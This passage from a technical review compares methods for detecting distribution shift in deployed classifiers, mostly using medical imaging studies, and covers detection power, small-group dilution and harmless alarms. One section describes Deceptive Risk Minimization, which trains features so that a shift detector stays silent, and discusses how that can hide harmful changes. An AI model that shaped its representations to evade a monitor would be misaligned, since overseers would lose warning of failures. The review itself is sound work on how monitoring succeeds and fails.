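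A classifier can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Some familiar photographs are ambiguous because they contain several objects the classifier knows, and uncertainty scores separated these from new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifier is also at least as certain about some unfamiliar images, such as close-ups of striped textures, as it is about familiar ones. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

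Li and colleagues tested several proposed repairs:

- **Training on outliers.** Developers can train a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most new classes, but it cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.
- **Adding an "other" class.** A network learned to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice.
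- **Averaging over many models.** Bayesian methods and ensembles of networks measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. That uncertainty vanishes as the training data grow, while unfamiliar inputs remain possible.
- **Modeling the inputs directly.** A generative model estimates how probable an input is, but detection depends on how much more probable it is under some other distribution. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar data treats −2 as no less suspicious than 2 and reaches an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, reaches 0.92.

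Some reported failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) confirms the gap between real detectors and a classifier with access to unfamiliar examples. But in one benchmark it examined, the "unfamiliar" set included a class from the training data, and removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

Part of the critique doesn't apply to a monitor that tests whole batches. A detector for single inputs relies on features chosen in advance, without knowing which will matter, while a classifier two-sample test can learn from the new images which features separate them from the old ones. Ambiguous photographs also matter less, because they should be about as common in the reference batch as in an unchanged deployment batch.

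Overlapping features still reduce a batch test's power. If the scores in the dog experiment follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.537 corresponds to a difference in means of 0.13 standard deviations. With a very large reference set, a test at the 5% level would need about 360 dogs to detect this difference with 80% power. If only one new image in ten showed a dog, the test would need about 36,000 images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), tests on a network's features also generally detected a switch between two image collections more often as the batches grew. If the two feature distributions are identical, a larger batch does not help.

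### Training features so that a detector stays silent

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) explicitly trains models to remove shifts from their features. The method, DRM, is meant to help models work in new conditions. If conditions varied while developers collected the training data, features that don't reflect this variation should also be stable when conditions change later.

DRM keeps the training data in the order in which developers collected them and uses the betting detector described earlier, in which an imaginary gambler gets rich if the data shift:

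1. Convert each example into features and measure its distance to the most similar other example so far.
2. Compute the share of examples so far whose distance is smaller. Without a shift, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Let the gambler bet that they are not.
4. Train the network to minimize its error on the task plus a penalty proportional to the gambler's average wealth.

Majumdar tried this on a simulated robot that learned to put a red block into a bowl from 300 demonstrations, with three slightly different combinations of table and bowl colors. The gambler's wealth rose sharply soon after the first color change on the raw images and on the features of an ordinarily trained network, but it stayed low on the DRM features. When Majumdar then changed the colors much more strongly, the ordinary robot's performance collapsed but the DRM robot's did not.

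The robot was right to ignore color, and an alarm about it would have been unnecessary. But training selected the features partly because they didn't trigger the detector, so the lack of an alarm on those features is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. Suppose that in another warehouse, blocks on green tables belong in a different bowl. The robot would misplace every one of them while its features stayed the same. A monitor of the raw images could detect the green tables on the first day.

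Majumdar also warns that features may fool the detector used in training without fooling a different one, so an operator who monitors such features should at least use another detector. If the training data varied only in blue and green, the features may still depend on red, and a red table could make the robot fail. A feature monitor could detect that change because it would alter the features. Majumdar ran the detector only on the training sequence, so the experiment does not measure how often a monitor would miss a harmful shift in deployment.

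### How likely the features are to match

Rabanser and colleagues got their best results from the classifier's own outputs, and they doubt that such a match would occur without an adversary. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) supports this view with a short proof that a generic shift in the inputs also shifts any non-constant representation.

An exact match is unlikely in the road camera example because the dogs would need to have the trucks' features and also replace the same number of trucks. If 100 dogs appeared on top of the usual traffic, the share of "truck" predictions would rise from 50% to 54%. A chi-squared test comparing that day's predictions with those of an ordinary day would detect the change about half the time. A test comparing ten such days with ten ordinary days would almost always detect it.

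Arnal and colleagues note, however, that their result does not guarantee how large the shift in the representation will be. If the largest difference in the features is a fifth of the difference in the images, a test needs roughly 25 times as many images to find it. Features can also nearly match without an adversary or a coincidence, as in the network that confused dogs with cats because its training had never required it to tell them apart. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts by altering or removing pictures of familiar classes, so the good results for classifier outputs may not carry over to new kinds of objects.

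### Using more of the network

A classifier's output is the most compressed representation it has, so one remedy is to test an earlier layer. MAGDiff does this with activation graphs:

1. For one layer, multiply each incoming value by the weight of each connection it passes through. The resulting table of numbers is the input's activation graph.
2. Average the graphs of training images from each class.
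3. Measure the distance from a new image's graph to each class average. With ten classes, this gives ten numbers per image.
4. Run a KS test on each of the ten numbers and apply the Bonferroni correction.

On image data with simulated noise, blur and geometric changes, MAGDiff detected 41% of shifts on average with 100 images, compared with 25% for tests on the classifier's outputs. With 1,000 images, the rates were 80% and 59%. The gains were largest on blurred digits. When half of 100 images were strongly blurred, MAGDiff detected the change 85% of the time, while the output test detected it 1.3% of the time.

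MAGDiff sometimes worked better on earlier layers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, average power was 46% for the outputs, 45% for MAGDiff on the last layer and 54% for MAGDiff on the third-to-last. MAGDiff did not improve detection of label shift, where the outputs already summarize what the network has learned about the labels. It also cannot recover information that the network discarded before the layer being examined.

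Another approach is to keep the model's features and choose a detector that suits them. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that which score works best for single inputs depends on how tightly the features of each class cluster and how the classes are arranged. From eight such measurements, they predicted a shortlist of detectors for a new network without needing any unfamiliar images for it. The shortlist fell short of the best available detector by 55–80% less than the strongest fixed choice did. But they scored each shortlist by its best member, which an operator would not know in advance.

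### Using an independent network

A feature extractor trained separately from the monitored model may keep information that the model discarded. Yang and colleagues add a filter before the usual detector, using DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large and varied image collection. The filter flags any image that lies farther from the classifier's training images than 99% of those images do. The usual detector then checks the remaining images using the classifier's features.

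On colon tissue, a detector based on the classifier's outputs flagged 61.2% of familiar images when its threshold caught 95% of foreign ones. Adding the filter reduced this to 0.7%. The filter made little difference for new tissue classes, where the detector flagged 39.0% of familiar images without it and 40.6% with it. A detector that used only DINOv2's features also did poorly on new classes. Averaged over ten sets of images, it flagged 0.9% of familiar images when the others were foreign, but 79.7% when the others were new classes of the same general kind. An outlier can also make the filter's threshold too loose. In a set of rock photographs that included one of a marble countertop, the combined detector still flagged more than half of the familiar images.

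Developers can also build some of this independence into the model. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026, *Beyond the Class Subspace*) take the DINOv2 features of each training image, remove the directions that separate the classes, and train the classifier to predict what remains alongside its normal task. With a Mahalanobis score and a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, this cut the share of familiar images flagged from 25.6% to 13.9%. The deployed model needs no extra computation, but the operator has to retrain it.

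These figures concern single images. For batches, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) combines a test on the task model's outputs with an MMD test on a separately trained network's features. A second network may add little when the classifier's outputs already respond to the shift. In a medical imaging experiment in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the classifier's outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the outputs combined with an independent network.

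### Training on the new data and combining detectors

A classifier trained to tell old inputs from new learns features for that comparison. It could learn to separate dogs from trucks even if the monitored model's task never required it. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that such a classifier can still miss changes that an output test detects. The table shows how often four methods detected some of their simulated shifts with 1,000 records. The last column is their combination of the first two methods, with its calibrated threshold.

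| Simulated shift | Model's outputs | Input features | Old-or-new classifier | Outputs and features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Weak random noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Small changes designed to alter predictions | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Records far from the average mostly removed | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Some records replaced by blends of others | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

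Across all the simulated shifts and a no-shift check for each dataset, the combination was right in 75% of cases at this sample size, compared with 54% for the output test, 66% for the classifier and 69% for the feature tests. Part of the gain comes from the calibrated threshold, which the single methods in this comparison did not use.

Combining detectors helps only if they miss different shifts. Arnal and colleagues added the classifier's outputs to activation-graph distances from the same network and called the results unimpressive. They attribute this to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

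## Whether detectors can find a shift confined to a small group

A monitor can also miss a shift that affects only a few inputs. The change may be obvious in every affected patient, but a two-sample test compares whole samples, and most patients in them are unaffected. The best detector in Rabanser and colleagues' experiments missed a third of the shifts that altered a tenth of 10,000 images, and many patient groups make up much less than a tenth of a sample.

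### How the unchanged inputs dilute a shift

Suppose a share e of the deployment inputs comes from a new distribution Q, and the rest come from the same distribution as before:

P_dep = (1 − e) P_ref + e Q

The probability of any event A then changes by e × (Q(A) − P_ref(A)). Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the change is at most e in either direction. "The patient is aged z or younger" is an event for every z, so the distribution function of age changes by at most e at any point, and the same is true of every other feature.

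For K features, n cases in each sample and a significance level α, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) threshold with the Bonferroni correction is approximately √(ln(2K/α)/n). A gap of e reaches it when

n = ln(2K/α) / e²

With 32 features and α = 0.05, the numerator is 7.15.

| Share of inputs that change | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 720 |
| 5% | 2,900 |
| 2% | 17,900 |
| 1% | 71,500 |
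| 0.1% | 7.2 million |

A hospital that runs its detector on 10,000 patients a year would need about seven years to collect 71,500 cases. Even then, the test would raise an alarm only about half the time, and only if the affected patients differed from the others as much as possible in some feature. If 60% of them had a fever, compared with 10% of the other patients, the gap would be half the maximum and the test would need four times as many cases.

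If the hospital already records who belongs to the group, and the group's share doubles from 1% to 2%, a standard comparison of the two shares needs about 2,300 cases in each sample to detect the change with 80% power. The probabilities have again moved by one point, so the KS tests need more cases in large part because they have to allow for a change in any feature and at any value. They also apply one threshold to the whole range of a feature, although a share near 50% varies by chance about five times as much as a share near 1%.

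Overall accuracy hides the harm in the same way. If the pneumonia detector's accuracy on that 1% of patients falls from 90% to zero, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, to 89.1%, so the certified minimum of 88.8% still holds. The hospital would need about 7,050 randomly chosen labels to detect the drop with 80% power, and only about 70 of them would come from the group. If the hospital knew which group to check, two labels from that group would be enough, as with a complete reversal of the answers.

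In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four common detectors that use true labels to track a model's errors. They simulated loan applications, trained a decision tree on 10,000 of them, and then gradually changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen group. All four detectors were nearly perfect when the group made up about 10% of applications or more, and none did well with much smaller groups. Their false-alarm rates hardly depended on the group's size, so they did poorly on small groups because they missed shifts.

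In the paper's main example, accuracy drops to zero in a group that makes up 2% of the data, while total accuracy falls by about 2 points. Each simulated stream contained 200,000 labeled applications, and comparing the first 50,000 with the last 50,000 would easily reveal a 2-point drop. So the result also reflects how these detectors use their labels. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) describes a similar dilution in mammography. It tracks sensitivity, the share of cancers a model finds, with CUSUM charts. On one dataset, large simulated deviations in certain age groups lowered overall sensitivity only slightly.

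### Why each patient looks normal

Checking each input separately for oddness would avoid dilution, and it can work if the group is new. It fails in a subgroup shift, where a group already in the reference data becomes more or less common. For example, a hospital may validate an algorithm on patients of all ages and then use it mainly for the elderly. No single 80-year-old is unusual, because the reference data include many.

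In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) used the MNIST handwritten digits to test ODIN, a detector that flags images on which a classifier has low confidence. They set its threshold to flag 5% of familiar images. When they trained the classifier on every digit except 5, ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s. When they trained it on all ten digits and then showed it only 5s, ODIN flagged 4% of them, which is below the rate for familiar images. Yet the share of 5s had risen from about one-tenth to 100%, and a count of the classifier's predictions would have revealed the change.

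### Tests on retinal and tissue images

Two further studies tested whole batches of medical images. Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images*, used tissue images from five hospitals and about 130,000 retinal photographs. They trained one model to find tumors in the tissue and another to grade retinal damage from diabetes (diabetic retinopathy). The tumor model was 86.0% accurate overall, ranging from 75.9% to 92.6% across the hospitals. The retinal model was 86.8% accurate overall, ranging from 81.0% to 90.0% across ethnic groups. Its accuracy was 84.5% on images of only adequate quality and 84.3% on patients with other diseases.

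Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used the retinal images again in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* and varied the number of training images. The model's sensitivity to disease serious enough for a referral ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups.

Both studies compared three tests at the 5% level. The classifier test is a classifier two-sample test that compares the network's average scores on held-out images instead of its accuracy. The deep kernel test uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a learned kernel. The KS tests are those used in soft black-box shift detection (BBSD), which needs no training on deployment images.

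The researchers simulated a shift by drawing all deployment images from a single group. The classifier test did best overall, and the table shows how often it detected shifts in the retinal images. The researchers trained it on the full training data (up to about 78,000 images) in 2023 and on 1,000 images from each side in 2024. The ethnicity figures are averages over shifts to different single groups.

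| All deployment images come from | Share in reference data | Full training data, 50 test images | Full training data, 100 | Full training data, 500 | 1,000 training images, 50 test images | 1,000 training images, 100 | 1,000 training images, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other diseases | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of adequate quality | 40% | 86% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
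| One ethnic group | varies | 93% | 99% | 100% | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Women | 60% | 58% | 78% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from these photographs, and the shift to women was the hardest to detect. With 1,000 training images, the test detected the shift no more often than it would raise a false alarm. With 30,000, it detected the shift 79% of the time from 500 test images. In the 2023 study, shrinking the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels on each side cut the test's detection rate with 100 test images from 78% to 8%.

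The other two tests were less reliable. With 100 test images and the full training data, the deep kernel test detected the quality shift 22% of the time and the KS tests 24%, compared with 100% for the classifier test. The KS tests did well when the shift plausibly altered the grading model's predictions. In the 2024 study, they detected the shift to patients with other diseases every time with 100 images. On the tissue images, the classifier test detected the move to any single hospital very reliably, and the deep kernel test did well from about 50 images. The KS tests' results varied a lot between hospitals.

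These results reverse those of Liu and colleagues, whose learned kernel outperformed a classifier on small photographs. Koch and colleagues suspect the reason is that researchers know more about training classifiers than about training kernels. The network's design also matters. In the 2024 study, with 100 test images, a deep network detected the quality shift 81% of the time, while a shallow one like that in the original kernel test detected it 6% of the time.

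A shift to a single ethnic group was easier to detect when that group was smaller, because the shift changed more of the batch. Latin American patients made up about 69% of the reference images, so a shift to them alone changed less than a third of the batch. Only the classifier test could detect it, after training on 2,000 images. White patients made up 11%, so a shift to them changed almost the whole batch, and the classifier test needed only 100 training images.

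This also limits what we can learn from the studies about small groups. Their groups are small in the reference data but make up the entire deployment batch. Even when Koch and colleagues instead made low-quality images five times as likely to enter the batch, the share of those images would have risen from 40% to about 77%. If the share of patients with other diseases rose from 10% to 20% instead of to 100%, the difference between the two distributions would be a ninth as large, and a test would need roughly 81 times as many images. The classifier test detected the full shift 85% of the time with 30 images, so it would probably need about 2,400 to detect the smaller one as often, even if the network learned the difference equally well. A hospital that recorded these diseases could detect the same rise with about 200 patients in each sample.

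### Searching for a small region

Dilution affects a classifier test too, but how much depends on the statistic. When a group's share doubles from 1% to 2%, the best possible classifier labels everyone in the group "new" and everyone else "old", and is right 50.5% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, a test based on that accuracy needs about 62,000 held-out cases for 80% power. Comparing average scores, as Koch and colleagues did, needs far fewer cases because only the group's members receive a different score. The classifier must first find the group in its training data. The test then amounts to comparing the group's share in the two samples, which takes about 2,300 cases in each.

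Green, Balakrishnan and Tibshirani (2024), in *Two-Sample Testing with a Graph-Based Total Variation Integral Probability Metric*, designed a test for changes within a small region of the input space. It works in four steps:

1. Pool the two samples and connect each case to its nearest neighbors.
2. Search for a set of cases that contains a much larger share of one sample than of the other.
3. Penalize sets with many connections to cases outside, so that scattered cases picked by chance do not score well.
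4. Compare the best score with the best scores after shuffling which sample each case came from.

In their example, each sample had 1,000 cases with two features. In both samples, 98% of the cases came from the same distribution and 2% came from a small disk whose position differed between the samples. The graph test had more power than MMD with a Gaussian kernel at every false-alarm rate, whatever the kernel's width. It also identified a set of cases around one of the disks, so an investigator would know where to look.

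Green and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every test. With n cases and d ≥ 3 features, no test can reliably detect a change in a region whose width is much smaller than (ln n / n)^(1/d). A region of that width contains on the order of ln n cases, or about nine out of 10,000, so a handful of cases close together can be enough to detect a shift even if nobody knew where to look. But when there are many features, a region of that width covers most of each feature's range. Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 cases the width is about 10% of each feature's range for three features and 93% for 100 features. A test therefore needs a representation with few dimensions in which the group's members lie close together.

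### Comparing patients with similar patients

A group can also change internally without becoming more common. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, developed the details of their test that allows a chosen context variable to change. The context can be the probability that a case belongs to each of several groups, which a clustering algorithm can estimate without labels. The test then proceeds as follows:

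1. Set aside the contexts of some deployment cases, for example a quarter of them.
2. For each of these contexts, compute a version of MMD that gives weight only to reference and deployment cases with similar contexts.
3. Average the results.
4. Train a classifier to predict from the context alone whether a case comes from deployment. Reassign the cases at random with these probabilities, recompute the average, and repeat to find out what chance would produce.

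Ordinary MMD compares every case with every other, so the similarities between members of different groups add noise. In an experiment with photographs from six broad categories, Cobb and Van Looveren replaced the kinds of objects in some categories and used the model's predictions as the context. Their test had more power than ordinary MMD when only one or two categories changed, and the two were about equally good when three or more did.

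One category in six is still far more than 1% of the data. The test is also designed to accept changes in the groups' proportions, so it can't detect the shifts that Koch and colleagues simulated. An operator who needs to know whether a poorly served group is growing has to track its share separately.

### The price of watching many groups

An operator can avoid searching by listing the groups in advance and testing each one. Each test must then meet a stricter threshold, set here by the Bonferroni correction. The table shows how many cases each sample needs to detect, with 80% power, that one group's share has doubled from 1% to 2%.

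| Groups on the list | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,300 |
| 32 | 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 7,100 |
| 192,099 | 10,600 |

The number of cases needed grows slowly as the list gets longer. Even with the longest list, the operator needs far fewer than the 71,500 cases required for KS tests on 32 features, provided that the affected group is on the list.

The last row uses 192,099 groups, the number that *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2024) monitored at once in census data. Its method, DriftInspector, lists every combination of attributes that covers at least 1% of the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. It then uses labels to compare the model's accuracy in each group between a reference window and the current one. It raises an alarm if the difference in any group exceeds five standard errors,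 which is close to the 5.15 that a Bonferroni correction would require for that many groups.

To test DriftInspector, the researchers reversed the correct answers for many members of one group and varied the group's size. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of these changes on average and had a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. The best detectors that track overall accuracy missed about 25%. DriftInspector has trouble identifying which group changed, because the groups overlap. In an example with photographs of faces, the altered group ranked only 17th, and many of the groups above it were subsets of it.

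The strict threshold also means that accuracy in a very small group must fall sharply before the method raises an alarm. Each window in the census experiment held about 4,070 people, so a group making up 1% of a window had about 41. By the method's formula, accuracy in such a group would have to fall from 90% to about 43% before the difference reached five standard errors.

A less strict alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that have not changed. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the M p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/M, and flags the groups with the k smallest p-values. If ten of 100 groups have clearly changed, the threshold becomes ten times as high as Bonferroni's. If only one has changed, the threshold is typically the same as Bonferroni's, so the procedure helps little in detecting a shift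 confined to one small group.

Testing every group against the same reference data makes the p-values depend on one another, so the procedure may not be valid. Giving each group its own part of the reference data avoids this dependence but leaves little data for each test. *Finding Distributions that Differ, with False Discovery Rate Control* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) introduces p-values that can reuse all the reference data and proves that the procedure remains valid with them. The test requires a single score for each case. It compares one quantile of a group's scores, such as the median, with the reference scores, so it cannot detect a change that leaves that quantile the same.

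Some methods test the whole sample first and examine smaller regions only after an alarm. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) does this for driving data, using the nearest neighbors of each case. This requires fewer tests, but the first test may miss a shift in a small group because the unchanged cases dilute it. Identifying what changed also takes more data than detecting a change. In simulations in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), two of five categories changed. With 500 cases in each sample, the test clearly detected the change, but the method identified exactly the right categories only 61% of the time. With 5,000 cases, it did so 98% of the time.

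### Groups that nobody has named

A model may fail in a group that recorded attributes such as age and sex do not describe. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues used an algorithm to form 15 groups from a general-purpose image network's features and the monitored model's predictions, without diagnoses or patient records. On chest X-rays, the model was around 90% accurate in most of these groups but below 60% in some. Groups based on age, sex and other recorded attributes revealed no such failures. On skin photographs, the algorithm found a group of 738 images, about 1% of the test set, on which the model was only 5% accurate.

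An operator could count, without any labels, how many deployment images fall into each of the 15 groups. About 4,200 images in each sample would be enough to detect that a group making up 1% of images had doubled its share. But the operator would still need labels to measure the model's accuracy in each group.

A random sample of 250 cases includes only two or three from a group that makes up 1% of the data. The operator can instead label a fixed number of cases in each group. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 70 labels per group, so 15 groups need at least 1,050, and more after a correction for 15 tests. With fewer labels, chance differences between groups can look like failures. If the model is right about 15 of 20 cases in a group, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 51% to 91%. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* avoided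 this problem by using more than 60,000 evaluation cases, so the smallest group it identified had over 300 patients.

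## How often alarms and losses of accuracy coincide

A monitor can miss harmful shifts in small groups or in anything its features leave out. It can also raise alarms for harmless shifts, and an operator needs to know how often that happens to judge how likely it is that the model's accuracy has fallen when an alarm is raised.

### Why most alarms can be harmless

Suppose the hospital checks its pneumonia detector on 50 weekly batches of patients. In 5 of them, a shift has lowered accuracy by more than the tolerance. In 20, the inputs have shifted but accuracy has held, and in the other 25 nothing has changed. The monitor raises an alarm on 80% of the harmful shifts, 70% of the harmless ones and 5% of the unchanged batches. These numbers are illustrative, but the proportion of shifts that are harmful, 5 out of 25, is close to the 17% that Amoukou and colleagues found in their simulations.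 The table shows the expected number of batches with each outcome.

| | Accuracy fell | Accuracy held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 15.25 | 19.25 |
| No alarm | 1 | 29.75 | 30.75 |
| Total | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Only 4 of about 19 alarms, or 21%, come from batches in which accuracy fell. In general,

share of alarms with a real loss = h A_h / ( h A_h + b A_b + u A_u )

where h, b and u are the numbers of harmful, benign and unchanged batches, and A_h, A_b and A_u are the monitor's alarm rates on them.

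The operator directly controls only A_u, through the significance level, and lowering it barely changes the share of alarms that coincide with a loss of accuracy. If the monitor never raised an alarm on unchanged batches and its other rates stayed the same, the share would rise from 21% to 22%. Larger batches don't help either, because with enough data a test for any change would detect every shift, harmful or not, and the share would be 5 out of 26, or 19%. Fewer alarms on harmless shifts would help much more. If the monitor flagged 20% of them instead of 70%, the share would be 43%.

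The alarms still provide some information. The chance that accuracy has fallen is 10% for a batch picked at random, 21% after an alarm and 3% without one. If the hospital labels 250 random cases after each alarm, it needs about 4,800 labels a year, compared with 12,500 for checking every batch this way. But it would find fewer of the losses. A check with 250 labels detects a drop from 90% to 85% about 80% of the time, so if the losses are of that size, the hospital would confirm an average of 3.2 of the year's 5 losses by checking only after alarms, compared with 4 by checking every batch.

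### How often detectors respond when accuracy falls

To estimate A_h, researchers test detectors on shifts that they already know to be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues did this with eight detectors and three datasets:

- **Heart disease.** A model learns from patients in Cleveland and Hungary to diagnose heart disease from nine features, such as age and blood pressure. It then receives patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California.
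- **CIFAR-10.1.** An image classifier that learned from CIFAR-10 receives photographs from the newer set, on which it is less accurate.
- **Camelyon17.** A model that finds cancer in images of lymph-node tissue receives images from a new hospital, which stains and scans its slides differently.

Four of the detectors are familiar tests for any change: soft black-box shift detection (BBSD), a classifier two-sample test, MMD with a learned kernel, and a KS test on a version of the Mahalanobis distance. A fifth, H-divergence, compares how well a density model fits the pooled data with how well one fits each set alone. The ensemble method trains several networks and runs a KS test on how uncertain their predictions are. Detectron trains classifiers to contradict the deployed model, and D3M draws alternative predictions at random.

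In each of ten runs, Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 random batches of 10, 20 or 50 unlabeled cases and counted the alarms at a significance level of 10%. The table gives the average detection rates for batches of 10 and 50.

| Detector | Heart disease, 10 cases | Heart disease, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
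| Mahalanobis distance | 11% | 66% | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 13% | 64% | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9% | 27% | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| H-divergence | 15% | 37% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 23% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |

With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, five of the eight detectors found the shift 4% to 12% of the time, about as often as random alarms on one batch in ten would have. The shift is detectable, since Liu and colleagues' learned kernel found it in 74% of trials, but the kernel needed about 2,000 images from each set.

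Detectron, D3M and the ensemble did far better with the same 50 images. All three respond when the reference data leave the right answer unclear, which happens more often on the newer photographs. BBSD also uses the model's probabilities, but it tests each class separately. A general rise in uncertainty may therefore change each class's probabilities too little for any of the ten tests to detect.

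The ranking changes on the heart-disease data, where patients from different hospitals differ in many recorded features. With 50 patients, the classifier two-sample test detected the shift 98% of the time, more often than Detectron or D3M. When a harmful shift changes the recorded features this much, a monitor can detect it without using the deployed model.

D3M's figures are probably optimistic for a real deployment. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how often D3M detected the deterioration being tested, which an operator cannot do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. They also counted only runs in which D3M's false-alarm rate on fresh reference data was below 10%. Even among those runs, its detection rate on 50 heart-disease patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. Larger batches made D3M more dependable, and with 200 cases it detected all three shifts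 at least 99% of the time.

All three shifts are harmful, so a detector that responds to any change gets full credit in the table. The table estimates A_h but not A_b, which had the larger effect on the hospital's 19 alarms.

### Alarms on hospital data while accuracy held

Tests for any change in the data often flag harmless shifts, as Rabanser and colleagues found with the two halves of MNIST and with photographs of the same objects from new angles. Two studies followed hospital data over several years, which is closer to what an operator would see.

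Nguyen and colleagues used the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals to train and test a model that predicted which patients would die within 14 days from 900 features, including laboratory results and diagnoses. They trained it on data from before 2018 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The patients changed over that time. The share who died within 14 days rose to 4.5% in the first half of 2020 and fell to 3.0% in the second half of 2021. But the model performed almost as well as before, so nearly every alarm would have been unnecessary. At a 5% significance level, with batches of 200 patients, D3M's alarm rate stayed low, and the detectors that compare distributions raised alarms more often.

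The researchers also created a harmful shift in the same records by training a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and adding growing shares of patients over 85. Performance dropped clearly when the share was large, and all the detectors raised alarms. This result is weak evidence that a detector can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, since a test for any change should easily detect a group of very old patients. D3M's advantage was that it raised fewer unnecessary alarms in the years when performance held steady.

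Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, took between 2016 and 2020. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. The monitor compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, using an MMD test on the classifier's outputs and features from a separate network.

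The first wave of COVID-19 changed these X-rays in ways that radiologists could easily see. Hazy areas in both lungs became frequent from March 2020, while fewer patients came in with other diseases. The monitor detected the change, but with a delay, which may be partly because the researchers extended the time window whenever a month had fewer than 500 images. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 conditions, remained roughly stable.

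Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor proxy for data drift, so hospitals should monitor both. An operator who wants to know whether the classifier still works can conclude from the same result that a drift alarm does not necessarily mean a loss of performance. The alarm correctly detected a change in the patients, but performance had not fallen by the researchers' main measure.

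In further experiments, they replaced part of a set of 4,000 images with images from a single group of patients. The average AUROC again barely changed in most cases, so most of these shifts were harmless by that measure. Replacing 5% of the images caused an alarm when the new images came from patients aged 18 to 35, but it took 30% for inpatients or patients over 65. An increase in male patients caused an alarm at 40% with samples of 4,000 images, but never with samples of 500. A_b therefore varies widely with the sample size and the kind of patient, even for one monitor at one hospital.

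### When "accuracy held" depends on the measure

A certified error rate can stop applying while AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a new X-ray machine raised every patient's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but more patients without the disease would score above the threshold for a positive result. Averages can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for some individual conditions changed more.

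The way a hospital collects labels can create the same problem. Suppose a model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and 90% of patients are men. Each month, the hospital labels cases from 90 men and 10 women and measures an average error of 9.2%. If the patient mix shifts to 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the hospital will still measure 9.2% if it keeps labeling cases from 90 men and 10 women. An alarm about the inputs would then be the only sign of the loss of accuracy. Kore and colleagues use a similar example to argue for monitoring inputs even when labels are available.

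Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested how alarms relate to different measures of harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, applying ten kinds of change, such as blur, noise, rotation and lower contrast, at three strengths each. Two public classifiers processed the images, giving 60 combinations of classifier and alteration. For each combination, one MMD test compared the network's internal features on 200 altered and 200 reference images, and another compared its outputs for five diseases.

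The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 combinations and the output test in 52%, because the two tests measure different things. On unaltered images, each test raised an alarm in only 1 or 2 of 30 trials per classifier, so neither was badly calibrated.

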